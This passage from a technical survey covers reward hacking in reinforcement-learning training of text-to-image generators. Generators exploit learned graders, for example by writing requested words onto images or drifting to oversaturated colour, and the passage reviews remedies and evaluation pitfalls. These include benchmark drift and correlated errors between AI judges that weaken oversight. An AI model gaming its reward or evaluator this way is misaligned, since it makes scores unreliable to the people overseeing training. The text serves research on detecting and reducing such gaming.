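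A generator can lose variety even when its grader makes no mistakes. People may prefer the photograph by a small margin, but a user who asks for four pictures usually wants a choice, and a reward that scores each image separately doesn't account for how alike the four look. Each image can therefore score well while the set as a whole gets worse. Grader errors reduce variety further, because a style that the grader overrates crowds out the others.

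Training can lose more diversity than the formula predicts. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* notes that the KL penalty acts only on images the generator produces. If watercolours become so rare that none appear in a batch, the penalty gives no direct signal to bring them back. The generator may also drift towards images that the starting model hardly ever made, where the penalty is less reliable. Small deviations also accumulate over the denoising steps.

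Hong and colleagues found that Janus-Pro produced less varied images after training on the detector or on ORM. According to *DiverseGRPO*, most work on these training methods focuses on efficiency and overlooks this problem. At least part of the loss is avoidable. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that DRIFT, the method proposed in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, gave 9% to 43% more diversity than other training at the same level of alignment.

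### Is prompt likelihood open to exploitation?

Neither of the two main papers on prompt likelihood reports reward hacking specific to that reward. Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL for 380 steps of 512 images, about 195,000 graded images in total. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward without a KL penalty, one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", showed signs of overoptimization within 25,000 graded images. The generators and training methods were different, so this is only a rough indication that prompt likelihood resists reward hacking well.

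This reward may be exploitable because modern VLMs are good at reading. If a generator writes "three red cups" across the picture, those words should become more probable, whatever else the picture shows. This is the same as the turtle exploit, and a grader that reads better might be easier to fool this way.

The benchmark results suggest that generators haven't exploited their graders on a large scale by writing words on the picture. In Huang and colleagues' tests, training on prompt likelihood raised Z-Image's GenEval score from 82 to 91. GenEval uses a detector that recognizes objects such as cups, not words, so writing on the picture wouldn't explain the gain.

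Other faults would be harder to notice. If a cup has a malformed handle, the word "cup" may remain just as probable. In the main test of PromptEcho, Liu and colleagues told the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to ignore aesthetics and realism and consider only how well each image followed the prompt. So the judge might have caught unrequested objects or writing, but not the oversaturated colours or most of the distortions that Hong and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be weak for photographic aesthetics.

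Their detailed results contain a few declines but no clear pattern. After training, QwenImage-2512 fell from 94.4 to 91.2 on the part of DPG-Bench that covers whole-image properties. On TIIF-Bench's style prompts, it fell from 80.0 to 72.4 in the short version and rose from 60.0 to 69.0 in the long one. Researchers could test for the turtle exploit by running a text reader on images generated before and after training from prompts that don't ask for writing. To test for malformed objects, they could have people compare the same images on structure alone.

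## What reduces reward hacking, and what does each remedy cost?

The simplest remedy for reward hacking is early stopping, which Black and colleagues used. It takes little extra work, but it gives up whatever the generator could still have learned, and the same stopping point applies to every prompt. Later remedies are meant to keep the gains of longer training by restricting the generator or changing the grader.

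### Staying near the starting model

A KL penalty helps if the starting model's images are mostly sound and the damage from reward hacking grows as the generator moves away from that model. But the penalty applies to every change, so it penalises drawing the right number of objects more often as much as an equally large drift towards garish colour.

Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. They measured the side effects with ImageReward and DeQA, a model that rates visible distortions. Before training, the model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

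| Reward | Task score, without → with penalty | DeQA, without → with | ImageReward, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval check | 95% → 95% | 2.77 → 4.01 | 0.44 → 1.03 |
| Correct lettering | 93% → 92% | 3.66 → 4.06 | 0.58 → 0.95 |
| PickScore | 23.41 → 23.31 | 4.16 → 4.22 | 1.24 → 1.28 |

For the first two rewards, the penalty prevented nearly all the damage and lowered the task score by at most one point. With PickScore, image quality did not fall with or without the penalty, but the generator trained without it settled into a single style and produced nearly the same picture from different random noise. This doesn't show up in the table because each image was scored separately.

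Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because penalised runs eventually earned about the same reward as unpenalised runs and produced better images. The penalised runs took longer, and reward hacking still occurred on a few prompts. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for another type of generator, which reached a GenEval score of 0.93 after 3,300 steps with or without the penalty. Most other rewards were higher with the penalty.

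The penalty lowered scores more in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Flow-GRPO training raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3 from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty, but only to 21.84 with it. Lettering accuracy was 91% without the penalty and 80% with it. The penalised runs may simply have needed more time. Mao and colleagues also found the strength hard to set, because a large penalty blocked learning and a small one didn't prevent hacking.

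### Combining graders

Adding up several rewards works best when the graders make different mistakes, but a gain on one score can still outweigh a loss on another. If oversaturated colour raises one score by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.1, the total rises by 0.2 and training reinforces the oversaturation. Giving the first grader less weight would fix this case, but it would also reduce the influence of that grader's useful judgments.

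In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 alone and on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP. On UniGenBench, their benchmark of 600 detailed prompts, the starting model scored 61.3, the HPSv2 version 58.8 and the combined version 61.8. The score for following a requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2 with HPSv2 alone, but rose to 84.9 with both. Adding CLIP prevented the measured harm, but the combined version scored only 0.5 points higher overall than the starting model, and some oversaturation remained.

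When Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with a check on lettering, lettering accuracy reached 91%, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its starting value. Adding graders also can't correct a fault that all of them miss. ArtifactReward improved on the earlier rewards because it checked for malformed objects, which they largely did not.

### Larger graders

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained graders with 1 to 26 billion parameters on human preferences. Each grader takes a new image and a reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the new image is better. The references are the best of up to 16 images that the generator made before it was trained with this reward. People then checked whether the trained generators' images contained the main elements of 240 prompts.

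| Grader | Accuracy on preference pairs from other datasets | FLUX.1-dev, human-rated match | Seedream 3.0, human-rated match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger graders almost always gave better results, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies can withstand more optimisation. Training the grader on explanations written by a stronger VLM raised Seedream's score further, from 81.6 to 83.6. The explanations help by improving the grader during its training. When scoring, the grader saves time by answering "yes" or "no" before any reasoning, and the reward uses only that answer.

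The paper's evidence against hacking is less direct. Late in training, rewards from small graders fell within a narrow range, while those from the 26-billion-parameter grader stayed widely spread. Wu and colleagues take the spread as proof that the generator was still producing varied images and was not hacking. But a more discriminating grader also spreads out the scores for the same images. It might give two pictures 0.2 and 0.9 where a weaker one gives 0.55 and 0.60. Scoring both generators' images with one grader, or measuring their variety directly, would distinguish between the two explanations. The human ratings are better evidence of improvement, although raters judged how well the images matched the prompt and could have missed garish colour or a malformed hand.

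This remedy requires running a much larger model for every image, as well as making and ranking the references. Using the two worst of 16 candidates as references instead of the two best lowered Seedream's score from 83.6 to 80.6.

### Comparing images in pairs

Wang and colleagues blame much reward hacking on an "illusory advantage", their name for the way normalising within a group magnifies trivial differences in score. Their method, Pref-GRPO, compares every image in a group with every other one and uses the win rate as the reward:

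wᵢ = (number of images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

G is the number of images in the group. With eight images and a consistent ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Their standard deviation is about 0.33, so the best image gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53.

Pref-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's UniGenBench score from 61.3 to 69.5, while training on UnifiedReward's scores for single images raised it to 63.6. Pref-GRPO's largest gains over UnifiedReward were in lettering (47.1 versus 34.4) and logical reasoning (44.1 versus 32.1). Images from the UnifiedReward run gradually became unnaturally dark, but those from the Pref-GRPO run did not.

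The win rate alone probably doesn't explain all of this. It records the order of the images but not the distances between them, so eight almost identical images still get advantages from −1.53 to +1.53 if the grader ranks them consistently. A grader that always picks the darker image in a pair will also keep rewarding darkness. Besides the form of the reward, Wang and colleagues changed the grader. They used UnifiedReward-Think, a related model that reasons explicitly, as the pairwise judge, so some of the gain may come from the better grader.

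Pref-GRPO also scored best on four learned measures of image quality, but those measures are poor at detecting hacking. The oversaturated HPSv2 images scored higher than the starting model's images on all four.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight images takes at least 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and a group of 24 needs 276. Developers also can't use a group's average win rate to track progress, because if every pair has one winner, the average is always 0.5, however good the images become.

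### Rubrics written for each prompt

RubricRM, from Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), writes a rubric for each prompt before scoring two images, instead of relying on one overall judgment. The rubric lists several criteria, gives each a weight, and describes what earns each score from 0 to 4. An image's total is the weighted sum

S = Σᵢ wᵢ · sᵢ

For the prompt about cups, the weights might be 0.4 for number, 0.3 for colour, 0.2 for position and 0.1 for appearance. A plain image that scores 4, 4, 4 and 2 gets a total of 3.8. A prettier one with only two cups might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, for a total of 2.8. Anyone can see from the rubric that the plain image won because it scored higher on number, which has the most weight.

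Kan and colleagues trained the grader on about 32,000 pairs of generated images with human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example rubrics and scores after being told which image people had chosen, and the team discarded any example whose total score favoured the other image. The 9-billion-parameter grader agreed with people on 72.0% of pairs in MMRB2, a test of image comparisons. The best earlier reward model agreed on 69.2%, HPSv3 on 60.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 74.4%.

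Showing Gemini which picture people preferred ties the rubrics to human choices, but it may also teach the grader to rationalise. If people chose the more vivid of two pictures on impulse, Gemini still had to produce plausible criteria that favoured it. Kan and colleagues warn that the grader may inherit Gemini's biases. Their main experiments measure agreement with people's choices and don't train a generator, so they don't show how well the rubrics remain reliable when a generator is optimised against them. The grader also has to write a long answer for every pair, which would slow training.

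### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, target the exploits that gradient methods can find. They assume that these sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the pixels would make the score collapse, so they replace the score of an image with the lowest score among its close neighbours:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

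Finding the exact lowest score among nearby images would take too long, so the method moves the image one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest and grades the result. Suppose an ordinary image scores 0.80 and its worst neighbour 0.75, while an image that exploits the grader scores 0.90 and its worst neighbour 0.60. The original reward favours the exploit, but the smoothed reward uses the worst neighbour's score and so favours the ordinary image. A second version slightly changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels, and the full method uses both.

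Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward and measured the reward's sharpness, meaning how far the score fell under a small change. As sharpness increased, PickScore and ImageReward fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. But longer training could explain both trends, and PickScore and ImageReward are themselves learned graders.

Smoothing needs access to the grader's gradients and extra computation at each step, but no retraining or new labels. It should work best against faint pixel patterns. It probably wouldn't stop the generator from writing numbers on the turtles, because a slightly altered "six" still reads as "six". Oversaturated colour is just as robust to small changes.

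### Retraining the grader against reference images

All the remedies so far keep the grader fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can go on exploiting any error it finds. Mao and colleagues' Adv-GRPO retrains the grader as the generator trains. They had observed that PickScore and similar graders gave low scores to many high-quality images. They used Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, to make eight reference images per prompt, then trained Stable Diffusion 3 in a loop.

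1. The generator produces 16 images for a prompt.
2. The grader scores them, and the usual group-relative advantages update the generator.
3. The software compares the average score of the generated images with that of the references.
4. If the generated images score higher, it treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the grader to score references high and generated images low.

This is close to a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which one network makes images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In a GAN, the generator usually receives gradients through the discriminator. In Adv-GRPO it receives only scores. The loss for retraining the grader R is the standard one for a discriminator:

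L = −E_ref[log R(x)] − E_gen[log(1 − R(x))]

The first average runs over reference images and the second over generated ones. Let p_ref(x) and p_gen(x) be the probabilities of an image in the two collections. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each image gives the best possible grader:

R(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_gen(x))

Suppose oversaturated pictures make up 40% of the generator's output but only 2% of the references. If the grader can detect only oversaturation, those pictures receive a reward of 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05, and the others receive 0.98/1.58, or about 0.62, so oversaturation no longer raises the reward. Once the two collections match, every image receives 0.5 and the reward gives the generator no further training signal.

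The formula also shows that a fully retrained grader rewards resemblance to the reference images, much as ordinary training does. Mao and colleagues retrain only the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder, so PickScore keeps some of what it learned from people's choices.

Mao and colleagues also tried a grader with no preference training. It combines DINOv2, a network that learned visual features from images without captions, with a small added layer that learns to tell reference images from generated ones. The layer scores the whole image and random patches of it, and trains for ten steps for each step of the generator. This reward depends on the references even more directly. With anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime, and with science-fiction pictures it learned that style.

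Experts compared pairs of images for quality, aesthetics and match with the prompt.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore against ordinary Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 70.0% of choices for quality |
| Lettering reward plus similarity to references against Flow-GRPO on lettering | 85.3% for aesthetics |
| DINO grader against the starting model | 72.4% for aesthetics |
| DINO grader against Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 93.5% for quality |

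The second row uses a simpler method because the lettering check follows a fixed rule and can't be retrained. Its reward also includes CLIP's measure of how similar an image is to a reference.

These gains came with almost no loss in the original rewards. PickScore reached 22.78 with retraining and 22.82 without it, and lettering accuracy was 91% both ways. With PickScore, however, image quality was still somewhat lower than the starting model's, so retraining reduced the grader's bias but did not remove it.

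The size of the human evaluation is unclear. The main text reports 12,000 judgments by 12 experts across ten comparisons. The appendix describes 100 questions, each answered by three experts, for a total of 300 answers, perhaps per comparison. With 100 independent image pairs, a 70% win rate would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the larger differences are probably real.

The method needs reference images that are better than the generator's own. As few as 200 were enough in one test, but the references came from Qwen-Image, which is itself a learned generator. If Qwen-Image draws cup handles badly, a generator trained this way may learn the bad handles along with the better lettering. For a prompt that Qwen-Image can't draw, the generator would be trained on incorrect images.

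### Giving the grader tools

*Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the grader use measurements as outside evidence. The grader, SpatialCritic, is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that can call other vision networks to locate, count and outline objects and to estimate depth and orientation.

Suppose a prompt specifies a palm tree nearer to the viewer than a blue beach umbrella. SpatialCritic first splits the text into claims about the tree, the umbrella, its colour and the distances. It then marks the uncertain claims and chooses tools to check them. For a common relation like this one, it follows a fixed routine in which one tool outlines the two objects, another estimates their depth, and the grader compares the results. For an unusual request, such as two of three dogs facing a fountain, the grader plans its own sequence of tools.

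To train SpatialCritic, Tan and colleagues built pairs of images in which one meets the prompt and the other breaks a single requirement. A language model wrote the original and altered prompts, and three generators drew the images. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen VLM removed pairs that didn't show the intended difference, and human annotators checked the rest. SpatialCritic trained on 4,389 of these pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the right image, −1 for choosing the wrong one, and a small deduction for long answers.

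The test set has 5,572 pairs built in the same way.

| Grader | Depth | Occlusion | Position in the picture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no tools | 58.3% | 67.7% | 48.1% | 84.9% |
| The same model with tools | 88.0% | 81.5% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| With tools, after training | 90.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, no tools | 91.7% | 87.7% | 97.5% | 96.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the tools. Without them, the small VLM was near chance on position and not much better on depth. Stronger models depend less on tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better without any, and tools raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL only from 93.7% to 95.5%.

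Tan and colleagues then used SpatialCritic to train two generators and averaged seven scores from three benchmarks.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| GenEval check | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| GenEval 2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| SpatialCritic | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| SpatialCritic with a curriculum | 83.9 | 86.5 |

The curriculum starts with basic skills such as counting and depth, then moves on to prompts that combine them once the generator does well enough. On BAGEL, the curriculum contributed far more than the new grader. The training algorithm also mattered. On Stable Diffusion, a different algorithm with GenEval 2 as the reward reached 82.3, slightly higher than SpatialCritic without the curriculum.

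The collapse to 51.9 is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO results. ImageReward fell from 0.74 to −1.32 in this run, but only from 0.87 to 0.44 in their run without a KL penalty. The settings must have differed in some important way, so training on GenEval's check is probably less harmful than this run suggests.

The networks that find the tree, trace its outline and estimate its depth are all learned, as is the VLM that chooses the tools and interprets their output. Only the last steps, such as comparing two depth values or checking whether a count equals three, are exact. GenEval has the same limitation. The tools help because they were trained on other kinds of data. Depth networks, for example, usually learn from scenes with measured or computed distances, which captions rarely contain.

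The evaluation is less independent than the grader because Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged the generators' images, came from the same model family as both the grader and the filter for the grader's training data. Tan and colleagues also haven't tested what happens when a tool fails or developers replace it. Tools for spatial relations can't measure whether people will like a picture.

### Which remedies change the standard?

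Early stopping and the KL penalty limit optimisation. They are meant to keep the generator from exploiting the grader's errors, but they don't correct those errors. In the earlier example, where an odd glaze led the grader to score images wrongly, about 57% of images were right with the best penalty.

Larger graders, pairwise comparison, rubrics and smoothing aim to reduce the grader's errors or their influence. If the glaze no longer earned extra reward, the share of correct images could rise to at most 66%, because the grader would still make other mistakes.

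Reference images, measuring tools and newly labelled pairs add information, as does a second grader trained on different data. In the same example, a second check with independent mistakes raised the share to about 90%. RewardDance and RubricRM also add some information, because both train partly on human choices.

A mistaken grader needs new information to get closer to the ground truth. With the model that had learned to call an oboe a bassoon, a strong KL penalty would at best keep the share of oboes near its original 80%. Oboes would win pairwise comparisons, and if the same model wrote a rubric that included "shows a bassoon", it would give the oboe full marks. Correctly labelled photographs of both instruments could correct this error, which is one reason companies such as Krea still pay people to label images.

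The new source, including its faults, then becomes part of the standard. In Adv-GRPO, the source is the images that Qwen-Image generates. In SpatialCritic, it is the annotators' decisions about which pairs were valid and the estimates of several vision networks.

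## How can one tell whether a higher reward means a better image?

A rising reward shows only that the generator is getting better at earning it. Checking whether the images are better requires a second measurement, and most studies get it from another learned model. GPT-4o scores images on WISE and GEdit-Bench, an object detector and CLIP score them on GenEval, and a Qwen VLM scores them on GenEval 2. Many reward graders are also Qwen models, so the test and the reward can miss the same errors.

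The main test of PromptEcho is partly independent because the grader was a Qwen model and the judge was a Gemini model. But both models probably learned from much the same web images and text, and nobody measured how often they make the same mistakes about generated images.

Even a fairly accurate judge can report an improvement that isn't there if its errors favor the new generator. Suppose training changed the images without improving them, so that people would prefer the new image in 50 of 100 pairs and the old one in the other 50. A judge that is right 75% of the time and errs at random would give each generator about 50 wins. If there were a real difference, random errors would make it look smaller. But if the judge overrates some feature that training added, all 25 of its errors could fall on pairs where the old image is better. The new generator would then win 75 to 25, even though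 the judge is still right 75% of the time.

### How often do graders agree with people?

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested graders on 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators. Three professional annotators compared each pair without knowing which generator had made which image. The VLMs judged every pair in both orders, because many of them favour whichever image comes first. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

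| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| Annotators with each other | 95.3% |

Newer models have not closed the gap. In tests by Kan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B agreed with people on 72.7% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 70.8% and GPT-5.4 on 67.5%. They give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same score that Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, and the two papers' image editing scores match too, so the figure may be the older model's result. Small differences between the two papers mean little, because the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 62.0% in one and 66.6% in the other. *MJ1* (2026) reports that a specially trained judge with only 3 billion active parameters has since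 set a new record on the full benchmark, which also covers editing and reasoning.

How Hu and colleagues chose the pairs affects both ends of this scale. Before people saw the images, nine VLMs judged each pair, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts matched. This left harder pairs, so graders probably do better on ordinary ones. The filter also removed any pair on which all nine VLMs preferred the worse image, and such shared mistakes matter most here. The team then dropped about half of the remaining pairs because annotators disagreed or had no clear preference. The 95.3% ceiling therefore applies to clear cases, and people agree less often about images in general.

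Reinforcement learning compares images from a single generator, and graders are less accurate on such pairs than their overall scores indicate. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when the two images came from different generators, but only 70.4% when both came from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Across the benchmark's four tasks, taking a majority vote over nine answers raised the accuracy of GPT and Gemini models by about one point and did not raise that of Qwen3-VL models, so most of the models' errors must be consistent from one answer to the next.

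Whether the grader compares images directly or scores them separately matters more. According to *AutoRubric-T2I*, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred image 70.8% of the time when it compared two images directly, but only 36.6% of the time when it scored each one separately. The second figure is far below chance, probably because many scores were tied. The subject of the prompt matters too. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) shows that every judge did worst on prompts from WISE, with 47% to 66% agreement, so small gains on WISE warrant caution.

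VLMs can do far better with narrow questions. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of images that require knowledge of the world, has Gemini 3.1 Pro answer specific questions about each picture. Its answers matched people's 94.5% of the time, and its verdicts on whole cases 88.1%. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), by contrast, a Gemini judge and human annotators agreed on the correctness of only 66.5% of image outputs. Such percentages need a correction for chance, since two judges who both say "yes" 80% of the time agree on 68% of cases without looking at anything. The usual correction is

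κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It gives 0.82 for the single questions in *KnowVis*. A close relative of the measure gives 0.28 for the images in *Modality Maturity Index*, where many of the disagreements examined concerned edits that had not kept the original picture intact. That judge also marked images from its own model family, and the paper couldn't rule out that it favoured them.

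Training helps with narrow questions as well. *REVEALER* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a grader to draw a box around each thing the prompt mentions, then explain whether it matches the prompt, then score it. On EvalMuse-40K, where people had labelled each element as present or missing, the grader was 4.0 points more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro. But it had trained on other images from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over Gemini.

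A grader can also have high overall accuracy but completely lack a particular skill. In the caption tests by Su and colleagues, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward chose correctly 82% to 96% of the time when the wrong caption mentioned an extra object or attribute. On the WhatsUp test, where the captions differed in the positions of objects, all three scored between 50% and 52%. A higher PickScore may therefore be some evidence that an image contains the requested objects, but it is almost no evidence that they are in the requested positions.

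Preference reward models are also biased against detail. In a 2025 paper at the vision conference ICCV, Ba and colleagues found that graders built on CLIP and BLIP, a similar image-text model, gave low scores to richly detailed images that people rated highly. These graders largely measure how closely an image matches its prompt, and details the prompt doesn't mention weaken the match. A generator that learned to add attractive detail could therefore lose reward, and researchers who tested it with one of these graders would record the improvement as a decline.

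A VLM's accuracy on pairs predicts its usefulness as a judge when optimization against it is light. Hu and colleagues had seven VLMs each pick the best of eight outputs and found a correlation above 0.8 between a VLM's accuracy on their benchmark and the resulting gain on other benchmarks. With GPT-5 choosing, FLUX's score on one of those benchmarks rose from 73% to 79%. But picking from eight ordinary images gives little room to exploit the judge's errors, so the correlation may not hold for a generator that has trained against the judge for hundreds of steps.

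### How GenEval drifted away from people

A test that agreed with people when it was new can stop agreeing with them as generators change. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*. They had people judge images that eight generators made from the 553 GenEval prompts, collecting 23,226 judgments from three annotators per image. They then compared these judgments with the results from GenEval's software.

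| Generator | GenEval's software | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | +3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | +7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | +10.1 |
| BAGEL, with reasoning | 78.8% | 87.7% | +8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | +17.7 |

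The software scores the oldest generator slightly too high and the newest far too low. It ranks Gemini below BAGEL, although people judged more of Gemini's images correct. Its detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, and its rules fail on some correct images. For "a suitcase under a table", the boxes around the two objects overlap so much that the software is likely to reject a correct image. When a language model expanded the prompts first, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure further improvement.

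*EPIC* (2026) reports a result that fits the human study. When GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's software had failed, it accepted 190 of them. GPT-5.5 may accept too many images, though, and no people checked its judgments.

Drift makes moderate gains on GenEval ambiguous, because a generator can raise its score by drawing the right things more often or by drawing them in a way that GenEval's old detector recognises more easily. Papers often report improvements of two or three points. PromptEcho's gain of five points for QwenImage-2512 is less than half the error that Kamath and colleagues measured in GenEval's scores for that model's predecessor. Easier detection can't account for most of Flow-GRPO's large gain on positions, because people confirmed that gain on new prompts.

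Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements. An element is an object, a number, an attribute or a relation. People judged 85.3% of the elements in the best generator's images correct, but only 35.8% of the images fully correct. Most of the gap arises because a single wrong element is enough to make an image wrong. If each element were right independently with probability 0.853, the share of fully correct images would be 0.853³, or 62%, for three elements and 0.853¹⁰, or 20%, for ten, with an average of about 38% over the whole set.

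Qwen3-VL-8B answers one question about each element of the prompt, and the image's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct answers. A random correct image scores higher than a random incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% when the model answers a single question about the whole prompt. The scores still aren't precise enough to separate generators of similar quality. They put Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large slightly ahead of FLUX.1-dev (22.8 to 21.1), while people put it slightly behind (14.3% to 15.3%). The VLM was also stricter than people about verbs such as "chasing".

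Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't stop the drift. Kamath and colleagues repeated the marking with Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, released between August 2024 and September 2025. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each VLM gave marks that matched people's judgments well for generators older than the VLM and less well for newer ones. Asking separate questions reduced the decline, but this method may also drift over a longer period. Reinforcement learning could cause faster drift because it changes a generator's images within days.

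GenEval 2 relies on a Qwen model, so generators trained with a Qwen grader might have had an advantage in the results reported earlier. For BAGEL, however, self-grading beat a Qwen3-VL grader on this benchmark, so any such advantage was smaller than the benefit of self-grading.

### Images with a known answer

People's judgments are slow to collect and sometimes wrong, so it helps to test a grader where the truth is known independently. Simulated robots allow this because the simulator records the exact position of every part. VLM-RM, a 2023 method, trained simulated robots using CLIP to score how well each rendered frame matched a sentence describing the goal. In one task a car has to climb a hill, so its developers could plot the reward against the car's true position. The reward was correctly highest at the top, but it varied erratically along the way until they added realistic textures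 to the plain, diagram-like scene. The textures made the scene look more like an ordinary photograph without changing the task.

Altered pictures test counting more directly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a leg to pictures of 91 animals, a stripe to a shoe logo and a row to a chessboard. Five leading VLMs answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy overall and 2.12% for animal legs. Of the wrong answers about legs, 94% were the usual number for the animal.

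The failure seems to occur after the vision encoder, when the language part of the model produces an answer. A simple classifier that read the output of the VLMs' vision encoders could tell the leg counts apart 95% of the time, so the information was still present at that stage. Removing the background raised average accuracy over all the tasks by 21 points, which suggests that a familiar scene prompts the VLMs to give the usual answer.

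Newer models do better but remain far behind people. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, with reasoning switched off.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 VLMs | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best on altered pictures | – | 64.6% |

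In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models again gave the usual count. Warning them that some images had been altered raised their average by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason first raised those four models' average by 3.8 points. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual count for roughly two thirds of the pictures with something removed and 22% to 36% of those with something added.

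Vo and colleagues also asked the VLMs "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about the five-legged animals, and equivalent questions about the other altered pictures. The VLMs were right 25% of the time. Rewards based on the probability of "yes" use the same form of question, so a generator that gives a dog an extra leg by mistake may lose no reward for it. If someone asks for an unusual number on purpose, the grader may even penalise the correct image.

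Generators have the same bias. Vo and colleagues found that when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

### When two judges make the same mistake

A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the grader's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a study of language models, measured how much more similar models' errors are than their accuracy alone would produce. This similarity was greater among more capable models, whose mistakes are also rarer and harder to spot, and harder questions explained little of the trend. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

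Both studies concern text, but altered pictures reveal a similar overlap. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer that prior knowledge suggests on 84.5% of altered counting pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B on 83.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 73.7%. If two models are wrong that often, they must frequently be wrong together. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same wrong answer on at least

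84.5% + 83.2% − 100% = 67.7%

of the pictures. For all three models, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 41.4%. The three come from different developers, yet on these pictures their agreement would usually signal an error.

For more ordinary cases, suppose the grader and a second judge each give a wrong yes-or-no verdict on 20% of images. If e is this error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about an image is

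e² + ρ · e · (1 − e)

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | Grader's errors that the judge catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 89% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 92% | 83% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

As the correlation between the grader's and the judge's errors rises, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the grader is right. If a study reports 92% agreement, the judge would still miss four out of five of the grader's errors at these error rates. The last column matters most after training, because a generator that exploits the grader produces more of the images that the grader misjudges.

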